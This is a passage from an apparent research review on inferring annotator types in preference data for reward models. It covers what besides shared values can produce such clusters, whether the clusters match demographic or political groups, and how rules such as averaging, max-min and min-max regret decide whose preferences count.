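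*P-GenRM* (2026) reports larger gains on the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built, averaging 2.77% over the best earlier method with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.99% with a 70-billion-parameter one. The method generates scoring criteria for each user and can also use criteria from similar users, which improves accuracy further. This result comes closest to showing useful groups, but it would be stronger evidence if criteria from randomly chosen users helped less.

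### Gains that accuracy cannot show

The answer can also depend on the metric. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusted a pooled model's predictions to the way each PRISM participant used the rating scale, since some people give high scores to everything and some use only a narrow range. Fitting an offset and a slope for each person, pulled towards the population average, reduced the error in predicted scores by 8.58%. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%, because adding a constant to someone's scores or multiplying them by a positive number cannot change which response scores higher.

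The offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, so the participants differ in a way that researchers can recover, but not necessarily in what they prefer. Clustering people by their raw scores might well separate generous raters from strict ones, and a developer could mistake these for groups with different values.

Accuracy can also understate differences that matter. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found clear correlations in people's tastes for films and sushi, although modelling them hardly improved accuracy. In the Netflix data, people who liked *Memento* tended to dislike *Pearl Harbor*. According to the sushi model, sea urchin divides people, and those who like it tend to like tuna less. The two-item menu from the simpler logit model had two kinds of tuna, while the one from the correlated model had sea urchin in place of one of them. The correlated model's menus of two or three items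 included more people's favourites.

These datasets have an advantage over chatbot data because many people rate the same items. Correlations in the ratings show that some human preferences have recoverable structure, but the correlated model cannot show whether that structure consists of separate groups.

### What else could produce a cluster

Suppose a researcher does find a cluster of annotators in a real dataset. It could have several causes besides shared values.

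Meta Reward Modeling correctly predicted only 38% of choices for the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy below 50% suggests that these users have an opposite standard, but choosing the worst tenth after testing also selects for bad luck. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly and each user had 15 independent test pairs, the worst tenth would average about 43%. Pairs from the same conversation aren't independent, so this average would be lower.

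**Carelessness.** Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, treat attentiveness as the hidden variable instead of taste. Their system shows users one response from a stronger language model and one from a weaker model. If fully attentive users pick the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, picks it with probability

½ + η × (μ − ½)

EM estimates how attentiveness (η) varies across the population and infers each user's η from their choices. With μ = 0.98, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 98% of the time, and a user with η = 0.2 picks it about 60% of the time.

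But a careful user who likes the weaker model's plainer style might also pick the stronger model 60% of the time, and would get the same low score. Cai and Li note a related ambiguity, that a μ of 0.6 with full attention predicts the same choices as a μ of 1 with an attentiveness of 0.2. They resolve it with prior knowledge about μ, and their main analysis assumes that μ is known and equal for everyone, so it doesn't allow annotators to have different standards.

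The test of the method used 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. In one setting, discarding the least attentive 20% of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 63% to 67%. All the attentive users followed the same reward model, so there was no minority with different preferences for the filter to remove by mistake.

The pattern of a person's choices contains more information than how often they pick the weaker model overall. A careless person's choices are hard to predict on any pair. Someone who likes plain answers picks the weaker model mainly when its answer is plainer, and would do so again if shown the same pair. In a mixture of reward models, a careless type should have reward differences close to zero on every pair, while a type with its own values should have large differences on at least some pairs.

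**Position and length habits.** Habitually picking the left response can produce a cluster unrelated to content. Length is harder to interpret, because someone may pick long answers because they like detail or because they skim and assume longer is better. In Community Alignment, always predicting the response with more words is right for only 50.8% of held-out choices, so length has almost no effect on average. Two equal groups with opposite habits would produce the same average, but then RBD's personal part should have improved accuracy, provided that the embeddings encode length.

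PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so a cluster may consist of people who asked about similar things. Someone who asks easy questions that both language models answer well will also pick each model about half the time, and can therefore seem inattentive. In Community Alignment, at least ten annotators judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers could use those sets for the permutation test described earlier, which shuffles choices among people who judged the same pair.

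**Ambiguous tasks.** Some disagreement comes from the task rather than the people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders who sorted texts into categories. In the more reliable studies, agreement with a held-out human fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided the other humans. Annotators who stick to different readings of a task can form stable groups even if they all want the same things from a chatbot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

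### Checks that separate these causes from values

Repeating questions is the obvious check, but several of these causes would pass it.

| Possible cause | Same answer when asked again? | More specific check |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often not | Include pairs in which one response is clearly worse |
| Position habit | Yes, unless the sides change | Swap the two responses |
| Length habit | Yes | Vary the length while keeping the content the same |
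| Different prompts | Yes | Have everyone judge the same comparisons |
| Different reading of the task | Yes | Ask for reasons, or define the criterion and ask again |
| Use of the rating scale | Yes | Compare only the order of each person's scores |

Some of these checks take little extra work. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two responses were. It repeated pairs after a delay with the order reversed, and added pairs of identical responses. Annotators gave the identical pairs the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 cases, which is good evidence that they were paying attention. Written reasons may help with existing data. For example, annotators explained 44% of the choices in Community Alignment, so researchers could check whether members of a cluster give similar reasons.

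Removing inconsistent annotators without these checks risks changing the results a lot. Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those annotators may have been careless, while others may have had views that depended on details of the prompt.

A cluster based on values should also predict choices in new situations. For example, researchers could infer clusters from conversations about politics, then test them on questions about family or work by having everyone judge the same comparisons. Habits of favoring responses by position or length might also carry over, so the new comparisons would need to swap the responses' positions and match their lengths. If the clusters still predicted people's choices better than a pooled model, shared values would be a much more plausible explanation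 than any of the causes in the table.

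## Do inferred groups match demographic or national groups?

Even if a cluster passes these checks and its members share a standard for judging responses, the developer still doesn't know who they are. If most of them come from one country or age band, recording that label would have been an easier way to find them. But if the mix of countries and ages is the same as among all the annotators, the developer could have found the group only through its members' choices.

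In most studies so far, inferred groups do not match age, gender or ethnic groups, but they match political groups when the questions are political. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who labelled texts as toxic, sexist or biased, or who answered opinion polls, and very little comes from people choosing between chatbot responses.

### Comparing two groupings

The comparison starts with a table of how many people from each self-reported group fall into each inferred type. For example, with 100 annotators from nation A and 100 from nation B, type 1 might include 70 people from A and 30 from B.

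| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nation A | 70 | 30 |
| Nation B | 30 | 70 |

A chi-squared test compares these counts with the counts expected if nation and type were unrelated, 50 in every cell. The researcher squares the difference between the two counts in each cell, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results across cells. Here the sum is 4 × 20² / 50 = 32. Unrelated groupings would give a sum above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test becomes unreliable when expected counts fall below about five, which often happens with small demographic groups.

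The chi-squared value grows with the number of annotators, so a large value may reflect a large sample instead of a strong link. Cramér's V corrects for this:

V = √[ chi-squared / (n × (m − 1)) ]

n is the number of annotators, and m is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. V is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for the strongest possible link. In the example, V is √(32/200), or 0.4. In a two-by-two table, V² is the share of the variance in type membership that nation explains, which is 16% here.

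The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs of people that both groupings put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance agreement. It is also used to measure whether clusters are stable between runs. In the example, the index is 0.16. The index can be low even when one grouping determines the other. If each nation had two equally large types of its own, a person's type would determine their nation, so V would be 1, but the index would be only 0.50.

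These measures describe who belongs to each group, but for a reward model it matters more which grouping predicts people's choices. In the earlier sample-size example, two types disagreed on 20% of pairs, where one type picked the first response with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. On those pairs, a model given a person's type predicts 70% of choices correctly, a model given only the person's nation predicts 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, and a pooled model predicts 50%. Over all pairs, type therefore adds 4 percentage points of accuracy over the pooled model, and nation adds 1.6. For a fair comparison, researchers must test both groupings on held-out choices.

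### How misplaced annotators hide a real link

Inferred types contain errors. With 15 comparisons per person, the algorithm in that example put about 22% of annotators (21.6%, more exactly) in the wrong type. Type 1 would then appear to include 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216 = 61% of nation A and 39% of nation B, so the gap between the nations would shrink from 40 points to about 23. In general,

apparent gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

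where e is the share of each type that the algorithm misplaces. At e = 0.5 the types are random and the gap disappears.

| Measure, 200 annotators | True types | Inferred types |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between nations | 40 points | 23 points |
| Chi-squared | 32 | 10 |
| Cramér's V | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.16 | 0.05 |

This link remains significant, but a weaker one might not. A true gap of 20 points would shrink to about 11 and give a chi-squared value of 2.6, below the threshold of 3.84. The study would need about three times as many annotators to make up for the errors.

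A researcher who knows the error rate e, for instance from tests on simulated annotators, can correct the apparent gap between two nations by dividing it by 1 − 2e, but only if the rate is the same in both. Suppose type 1 makes up 70% of both nations, but people in nation A made 225 comparisons each and people in nation B made 15. The algorithm would misplace almost nobody in nation A but more people in nation B, so type 1 would appear to make up 70% of A and 61% of B solely because people in B made fewer comparisons.

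### Labels for sexism, toxicity and safety

In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) found almost no match between annotator clusters and demographics. They studied 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not. They used K-means to group these annotators by how often each called a tweet sexist, how often each agreed with the majority, and how evenly each person's labels split between yes and no. Members of the three resulting clusters called 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist on average.

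Chi-squared tests found no significant association between these clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The largest Cramér's V was 0.13, for ethnicity, and the values for gender and age were below 0.07. V cannot be negative, so even unrelated groupings usually score above zero. With 348 people, three clusters and, say, six ethnic categories, chance would give a V of about 0.12. The sample was large enough to detect a V of 0.23, the value in the example after misplacement, so a strong link between these clusters and the demographic or national groups is unlikely.

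The clusters are quite crude because they mostly reflect how readily a person calls a tweet sexist. Two people who each call 44% of tweets sexist may have picked completely different tweets. Each set of about 57 tweets also went to a separate panel of six people, so a person's rate depends partly on which tweets they saw. This would make any demographic link harder to see.

Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate from an earlier paper that demographic attributes explain roughly 8% of the variance in sexism labels. With two equally large groups, that could mean a sizable gap, with 64% of one group and 36% of the other saying yes. The total variance presumably also includes variation between tweets, which the annotators' demographics cannot explain. If so, demographics would account for more than 8% of the disagreement about any one tweet.

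Tests of how well models predict people's labels have also found little benefit from demographics. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used toxicity labels that 5,002 people in the United States gave to 22,360 online comments. The basic model had a separate output layer for each person. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as one shared by all women. A third version kept these layers but shuffled people among the groups. If gender carried extra information, the version with real groups should have predicted labels better than the version with shuffled groups.

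Grouping annotators by gender did not significantly improve the model's predictions of their toxicity labels. For women's labels, the F1 score, which gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight, was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones. Grouping by age, education or sexual orientation made no significant difference either. But the model already had about 17 training labels from each person, so demographics could help only by adding information that those labels lacked.

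In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) removed that limitation by also testing their model on annotators whose labels it had never seen. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had labelled texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each label from the text and a line about the annotator.

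For annotators in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education to the model's input improved predictions somewhat. Adding the annotator identifier improved them much more, and using both was no better than using the identifier alone. For annotators not in the training data, demographics gave a negligible gain. Demographics had mainly helped with annotators whose combination of attributes was unique, so the model could use that combination as an identifier. A researcher who tested only on annotators in the training data could easily have mistaken this for a demographic pattern.

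### Clusters against the best demographic grouping

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) compared inferred and demographic groups by how well each predicted held-out ratings. In its method, one language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them. A second model predicts the person's other ratings from the description.

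The researchers formed clusters by sampling 100 descriptions and searching for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was assigned to the description that fitted them best. This is hard assignment with written descriptions in place of reward models. They then assigned new people to clusters using some of their ratings and predicted the rest. For comparison, they also grouped people by the single demographic question that gave the best predictions.

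| Dataset | People | Best demographic grouping | Clusters that predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 160 | Country | 2 |
| Hate-speech labels | 864 | Religiosity | 4 |
| OpinionQA (US opinion poll) | About 10,000 | Political ideology | 4 |

In DICES, the two clusters differed mainly in their tolerance for offensive language, much like the sexism clusters. The two clusters kept 60% of the predictive information in people's own ratings. When Sorensen and colleagues used four clusters, every demographic group was spread almost evenly across them. But the sample was small, with only 160 people. If two groups of 80 differed by 10 percentage points in the share of people belonging to a cluster, a chi-squared test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

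The comparison also depends on having some ratings from each person. Without them, nobody can place a new user in a cluster, and a demographic label may be the only information available. Demographic labels usually carried little information in these datasets. Giving the model all the demographic answers at once improved predictions significantly only in OpinionQA.

### Group differences that say little about individuals

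Demographic groups do label some texts differently. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) examined two hate-speech datasets and four groups defined by gender and ethnicity. Agreement was generally higher among annotators in the same group, while agreement between groups varied. *The Ghost Annotator* provides indirect evidence of such differences. It found that language models agree more with some demographic groups than others, which can happen only if the groups label the same texts differently or labelled different texts.

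Urbinati and colleagues also clustered annotators, using how confidently a hate-speech classifier agreed or disagreed with each person's labels. They repeated this with 11 classifiers, and the clusters' mix of genders and ethnicities changed with the classifier. A match between clusters and demographics can therefore depend partly on the classifier used to represent the annotators.

We may learn very little about any one member of a group from a difference between group averages. Assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. For example, the 2023 toxicity study by Orlikowski and colleagues cites research in which white annotators were, on average, more likely to label African American English as toxic, but any particular white annotator might not do so.

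Suppose 60% of group A and 52% of group B call a comment toxic. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap is more than three times its standard error, so the groups almost certainly differ. But the best guess for every person is still "toxic", which is right for 56% of people, so knowing a person's group doesn't make the predictions more accurate. The difference could still matter a great deal to a moderator who needs to know how each group would react.

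Even when groups differ strongly, knowing someone's group provides only as much information as a few of their choices. In the example of two nations, learning that someone comes from nation A changes the odds that they belong to type 1 from 1:1 to 7:3. A single choice on a distinguishing pair changes the odds by the same factor (0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3). Because one pair in five is distinguishing, nationality provides about as much information as five random comparisons. It therefore adds little once a model has 50 comparisons from someone.

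The size of the difference also depends on what people are judging. Both Orlikowski studies cite research finding that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic than others do. Such effects seem strongest when the content concerns the annotators' own group, according to the 2025 study. A dataset of requests for recipes or help with code could therefore show almost no demographic pattern, even if the same annotators would disagree sharply about a joke that mocks one group.

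### Political questions produce political groups

The strongest matches come from opinion polls. *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023) used 18,339 people's answers to 1,476 questions in OpinionQA. It represented each person by 16 numbers, chosen to predict that person's answers, and used K-means to sort the people into six clusters based on those numbers.

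Two of the six clusters leaned Republican and four leaned Democratic, and education levels also differed between clusters. One cluster was mostly Black and Hispanic, and the rest were mostly white. Every cluster still contained a mixture of demographic groups, so none of these labels could have replaced the clusters.

Some of this match comes directly from the questions. In one Republican-leaning cluster, 88% of members said that the Democratic Party represents people like them "not at all well", compared with 18% of the whole sample. Asking that question is almost the same as asking which party someone supports, so we would expect clusters based on such answers to follow party lines.

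The four clusters that Sorensen and colleagues found in OpinionQA also followed ideology. One consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, and another mostly of self-described liberals. But the clusters predicted answers better than self-reported ideology did, so they must have captured differences that the label missed, such as the one between free-market conservatives and those a cluster description called "populist on trade".

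The match is weaker when people judge political texts instead of stating their own opinions. Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, used one dataset in which 784 people judged whether news sentences were biased, and another in which 398 people judged statements about global warming. They counted a cluster as distinctive if its demographic make-up differed from the full dataset's by at least 10 percentage points. In their best model of the bias labels, 7 of 19 clusters were distinctive in politics and 4 in education. One cluster was 64% left-leaning, compared with 44% of the dataset. In the global-warming data, Republicans made up 66% of one cluster and 21% of the dataset.

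The political slant of some of these clusters may be due to chance. The method clusters labels instead of people, so labels from a few people could dominate a cluster. Vitsakis and colleagues acknowledge that their model, which receives annotator identifiers, may group labels by who gave them instead of by how people judge. If a cluster's labels came from 20 randomly chosen people, more than a third of the time its left-leaning share would differ from the dataset's by over 10 percentage points.

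### Tastes and choices between responses

A preference dataset records what people like, which may follow different patterns from what they consider offensive. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analysed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. As in VPL, an encoder turns a few of one person's judgments into a latent vector, here with four entries.

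In one dataset, 2,501 people rated the attractiveness of 102 faces. The latent vectors explained 71% of the variance in how strongly people preferred male to female faces. But they were poor predictors of which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, a person belonged to, even though sexual orientation would seem relevant to which faces people find attractive. Their accuracy was 33%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a dataset of artworks rated by 553 people, the vectors explained 82% to 85% of the variance in preference for abstract art and did not encode age or sex.

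The vectors were bound to capture tastes to some extent, because they summarise the same kind of ratings that define those tastes. Their failure to capture demographics is more informative, because it shows that the main differences in these people's tastes were not differences between the recorded demographic groups.

The artwork data also had no clearly separate types of rater to compare with demographic groups. Along the main dimension of taste, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the average, but they were the tail of one continuous distribution. The strength of any link between the clusters and age or sex would therefore have depended partly on where K-means divided that distribution.

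There is hardly any direct evidence from choices between chatbot responses. Sorensen and colleagues included PRISM in their tests, with 1,400 people and only about six choices from each. Descriptions inferred from people's choices predicted their other choices better than 20 demographic variables did, but the margins of error were wide. The clusters differed in whether people liked simple or comprehensive answers, which is not an obviously demographic division. EM-DPO separated simulated annotators from different countries, but the differences between countries were built into the simulation.

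A larger obstacle is that nobody has yet shown that PRISM or Community Alignment contains stable annotator types, and RBD could not recover personal preferences from either. Clusters that mostly reflect noise would not match demographic groups even if those groups had different preferences. Participants in PRISM also wrote their own prompts, so clusters could match countries just because people in different countries asked about different topics.

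### Variation within and between countries

Cross-national surveys avoid this problem by giving everyone the same questions. In Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey, everyone chose among responses to the same 60 prompts, translated where necessary. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. The survey used two dimensions from the World Values Survey (traditional to secular, and security to self-expression).

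The two dimensions divide people into four quadrants, one of which combines traditional values with an emphasis on security. In all five countries, a substantial share of people fell clearly into each quadrant. We therefore cannot tell from someone's country which values they prefer in a chatbot's responses, although some preferences may be more common in some countries than in others.

Countries can have clearly different averages and still overlap this much. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, two countries average 0.45 and 0.55, and scores within each have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 3,000 people from each, the gap between the averages is about 19 times its standard error. But a random person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a random person from the other only 64% of the time. The variance between countries is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the variance within them is 0.2² = 0.04,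 so country explains about 6% of the total variance.

Measurement error, like misplaced annotators, makes country look less important than it is. In the five-country survey, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 0.15. If so, the real variance within each country would be 0.04 − 0.15² = 0.0175. Country would then explain 12.5% of the real variation, and the rest would be between people in the same country.

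Differences between national samples can also have causes other than nationality. Higashi compared the artwork raters with 129 university students in Japan and China who had rated some of the same works. The students' tastes varied much less. Only 3% had tastes opposite to their sample's average, compared with 10% of the original raters. Culture might explain the difference, but so might the students' ages, how researchers recruited them, or the rating scale.

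Two countries can also differ in how much their people disagree, even if their averages are the same. Suppose nearly everyone in one country prefers balanced responses, while half the people in another prefer traditional ones and half prefer secular ones. An algorithm with two types would split each country in half, and Cramér's V would be zero. With a third type for people who prefer balanced responses, type would match country almost perfectly in the same data.

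## How do inferred groups change whose preferences count?

A developer who has inferred annotator types can train a separate model for each type and give each user the model for their type. This requires knowing each user's type, but a new user has made no choices from which to infer it. The developer can instead train one model for everyone, which requires a rule for combining the types' rewards.

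Pooling already applies a voting rule, although developers rarely choose it deliberately. A sufficiently flexible pooled model ranks responses by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first replace the annotators' choices with the majority's choice on each pair. The reward model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote. Inferring annotator types doesn't settle which rule to use. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that such methods change the electorate but don't by themselves fix the voting rule's problems.

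### Three rules for a single policy

Let R_k(π) be the average reward that type k gives to the responses of policy π. The simplest rule maximises the average over people, which weights each type by its share of the population:

Σ_k share(k) × R_k(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and the KL term penalises drifting away from it. A large gain for a few people can outweigh a small loss for many.

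MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off type instead:

min_k R_k(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The objective no longer includes each type's share of annotators, so a type with 2% of annotators counts as much as one with 60%. In each round of training, the algorithm finds the type with the lowest reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that type's reward.

EM-DPO compares each type's reward with what the type could have had. A type's regret is the reward it loses by not getting π_k, the policy trained for it alone:

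Regret_k(π) = R_k(π_k) − R_k(π)

Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret, counting negative regrets as zero:

max_k max(0, Regret_k(π)) + β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The practical algorithm starts with equal weights on the types. After each round, it shifts weight towards the types with the most regret, distributes this weight to annotators according to their posteriors over the types, and continues DPO training on the reweighted choices.

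Max-min and min-max regret can treat the same cluster very differently. Suppose one cluster consists of careless annotators, whose fitted reward is the same for every response, and the developer sets every cluster's average reward under the starting model to zero. The careless cluster's reward is then zero under every policy, so the max-min objective can never rise above zero. The starting model achieves zero without any penalty, so it is the best policy under max-min, even if other policies would be better for every other cluster. The careless cluster has no effect on min-max regret, because its regret is always zero.

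### What the trained policies did

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried max-min on their film-review example, where it produced reviews that were both positive and short. A single policy can satisfy both preferences because they don't conflict. In their larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated pairs of groups with opposed instructions. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's standard, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. In the 10:1 column, the second group in each pair is the minority.

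| Groups (first / second) | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| School student / PhD student | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| Concise / informative | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

Max-min raises the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points over pooling at 10:1, without lowering the first group's. But the max-min reward models were trained on evenly split data, so pooling at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, the second group gains about 4 points on average and the first about 1. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The policy also beat the original model when judged by either of two opposed standards, which suggests that some of the gain came from generally better answers.

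For EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues report the regret of each of the four inferred groups.

| Inferred group | Min-max regret | Pooled DPO | Equal mix of the four policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls, group 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| Opinion polls, group 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Opinion polls, group 3 | 1.73 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
| Opinion polls, group 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalities, group 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.98 |
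| Personalities, group 2 | 3.44 | 4.14 | 6.26 |
| Personalities, group 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.44 |
| Personalities, group 4 | 1.74 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

The largest regret is 46% lower than with pooling on the opinion polls and 17% lower on the personality data, where the fourth group does slightly worse. A group's regret can be zero because its own policy gives up some reward to stay near the starting model, and another policy may not. An equal mix of the four policies does worse than pooling on both datasets, so separating the groups and then averaging their policies can leave the worst-off group further behind than pooling does. These regrets also depend on EM inferring the right groups, since any group it misses is left out of the calculation.

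### When the worst-off group is small

Small groups stand to gain the most from max-min, but each supplies little data for its own reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) show in *SharedRep-RLHF* that this shortage can prevent max-min from helping them. The bound on the error of a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so a group that supplies 1% of the data has a bound about 4.5 times as large as one that supplies 20%. Max-min then optimizes the policy for an inaccurate estimate of the minority's preferences.

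Their alternative keeps the max-min objective but learns shared features from everyone's choices, much as LoRe does. Each group's data only has to determine how much weight the group puts on each feature.

Both methods were tested on simulated groups whose membership was known, so neither had to infer it. For film reviews, the majority preferred short ones, while the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. For school mathematics problems, the majority mostly wanted brevity, and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score, where higher is better. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scores 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

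| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helps most when the minority is smallest. On mathematics, plain max-min performs better once the minority reaches 15%, perhaps because the group then has enough data of its own and the shared features limit its model. Some scores fall as the minority's data grows, so results probably vary more between training runs than the small reported errors suggest.

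Max-min also requires identifying which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the amount of data sufficient for this grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the next. Halving Δ therefore multiplies that amount by 16. In their analysis, the worst-off group is the one whose ideal distribution of responses is most spread out. That could be a group with weak preferences, and the careless cluster is the extreme case.

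### The number of groups can decide the outcome

Suppose types A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of people. Policy X gives them rewards of 8, 6 and 3, and policy Y gives them 5, 5 and 4. The average over people favours X, with 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.4 compared with 4.8 for Y. Max-min favours Y, because the worst-off type gets 4 instead of 3.

Now suppose the developer fits only two types, and the algorithm merges B and C. If the merged cluster's reward is the weighted mean of the two, X gives it (0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.5 = 4.8 and Y gives it 4.6. Max-min now picks X, even though nobody's preferences have changed, because type C's low reward from X is averaged with B's higher one.

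A developer could use nations instead. Suppose nations P and Q are the same size. P is 60% type A, 30% B and 10% C, and Q is 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, so the totals are the same as before.

| Groups | Rewards under X | Rewards under Y | Max-min picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 8, 6, 3 | 5, 5, 4 | Y |
| A, and B merged with C | 8, 4.8 | 5, 4.6 | X |
| Nations P and Q | 6.9, 5.9 | 4.9, 4.7 | X |

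With these rewards, max-min over nations, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off nation, could pick Y only if type C made up more than half of some nation. It therefore doesn't protect a minority spread across many nations.

The average is 6.4 for X and 4.8 for Y however the developer groups people, provided each group is weighted by its share of the population. If X and Y are the only policies available, min-max regret also picks X in all three cases, because type C gets 1 point less from X than from Y, while type A gets 3 points less from Y than from X. But regret can depend on the grouping too. If X gave type C −1 instead of 3, min-max regret would pick Y with three types and X after the merger.

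Choosing the number of types is therefore partly a decision about whom to protect, even if the developer makes it by comparing held-out likelihoods. Larger datasets can support more types, so max-min could switch from X to Y just because more people took part. Nations have an advantage as groups because their borders don't depend on the size of the dataset. A census also gives each nation's true share of the population, whereas the developer knows a latent type's share only among annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about pooling, noting that if the annotators are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the policy does not optimise society's preferences.

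### The argument for averaging

Shirali and colleagues argue that the limits of choice data leave little freedom in choosing a rule to combine the rewards of different annotator types. Choices depend only on reward differences, so no amount of data can determine a constant added to all of one type's rewards. The rule should therefore rank responses the same way whatever constants the fitted model has.

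Max-min fails this test. If we add 3 to all of type C's rewards in the example, X gives the three types 8, 6 and 6, while Y gives them 5, 5 and 7. Type C would still make the same choices, but max-min now picks X instead of Y. The average reward rises by 0.6 for both policies, so X stays ahead by 1.6.

The general proof takes a rule f that turns the types' rewards for one response into a single score. If adding constants to the types' rewards must never affect the ranking, and the possible responses are varied enough, the difference in score between two responses can depend only on each type's difference in reward. Then f must satisfy an equation of the form ψ(a + b) = ψ(a) + ψ(b), whose only continuous solutions are linear, so f is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. This rules out max-min and Nash welfare, which multiplies the rewards together. Shirali and colleagues set the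 weights equal to the population shares because, they argue, treating people unequally would need a strong justification.

An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports the same conclusion. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it as showing that social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choices between gambles, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is.

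Neither result shows how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. If type C had the same tastes but chose less consistently, its fitted reward differences would be smaller, so it would have less influence on the average. Although the arbitrary constants don't affect the average, using it means treating consistency as a measure of how much someone cares.

### Why pooling does not produce the average

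Standard DPO ranks responses by Borda count rather than by this average. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people give a response a reward of 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and give it −10. Everyone gives the alternative 0.5. The average reward is −0.1 for the offensive response and 0.5 for the alternative, so maximising the average would protect the minority by favouring the alternative. But people pick the offensive response in 56% of the pooled comparisons, so DPO ranks it first.

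The same example shows why anonymous data cannot reveal the average preference. If everybody mildly preferred the first response, by a reward difference of 0.24, people would also pick it 56% of the time. The anonymous choices would be identical in the two populations, even though the average favours the first response in this one and the alternative in the earlier one.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem in which a language model may produce many near-duplicates of one answer and few of another. Whoever samples the responses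 therefore influences whose preferences prevail, even with unlimited data.

A model can learn the average reward directly if every type judges every pair, but this wastes most of the data. Suppose three equally common types pick the first response with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their reward differences are 2.2, 2.2 and −2.2, which sum to 2.2. All three pick the first response with probability 0.081 and the second with probability 0.009. The odds among unanimous cases are therefore 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.2, which matches the sum. A loss that uses only unanimous cases can therefore learn the average, but here it discards 91% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard every case of disagreement.

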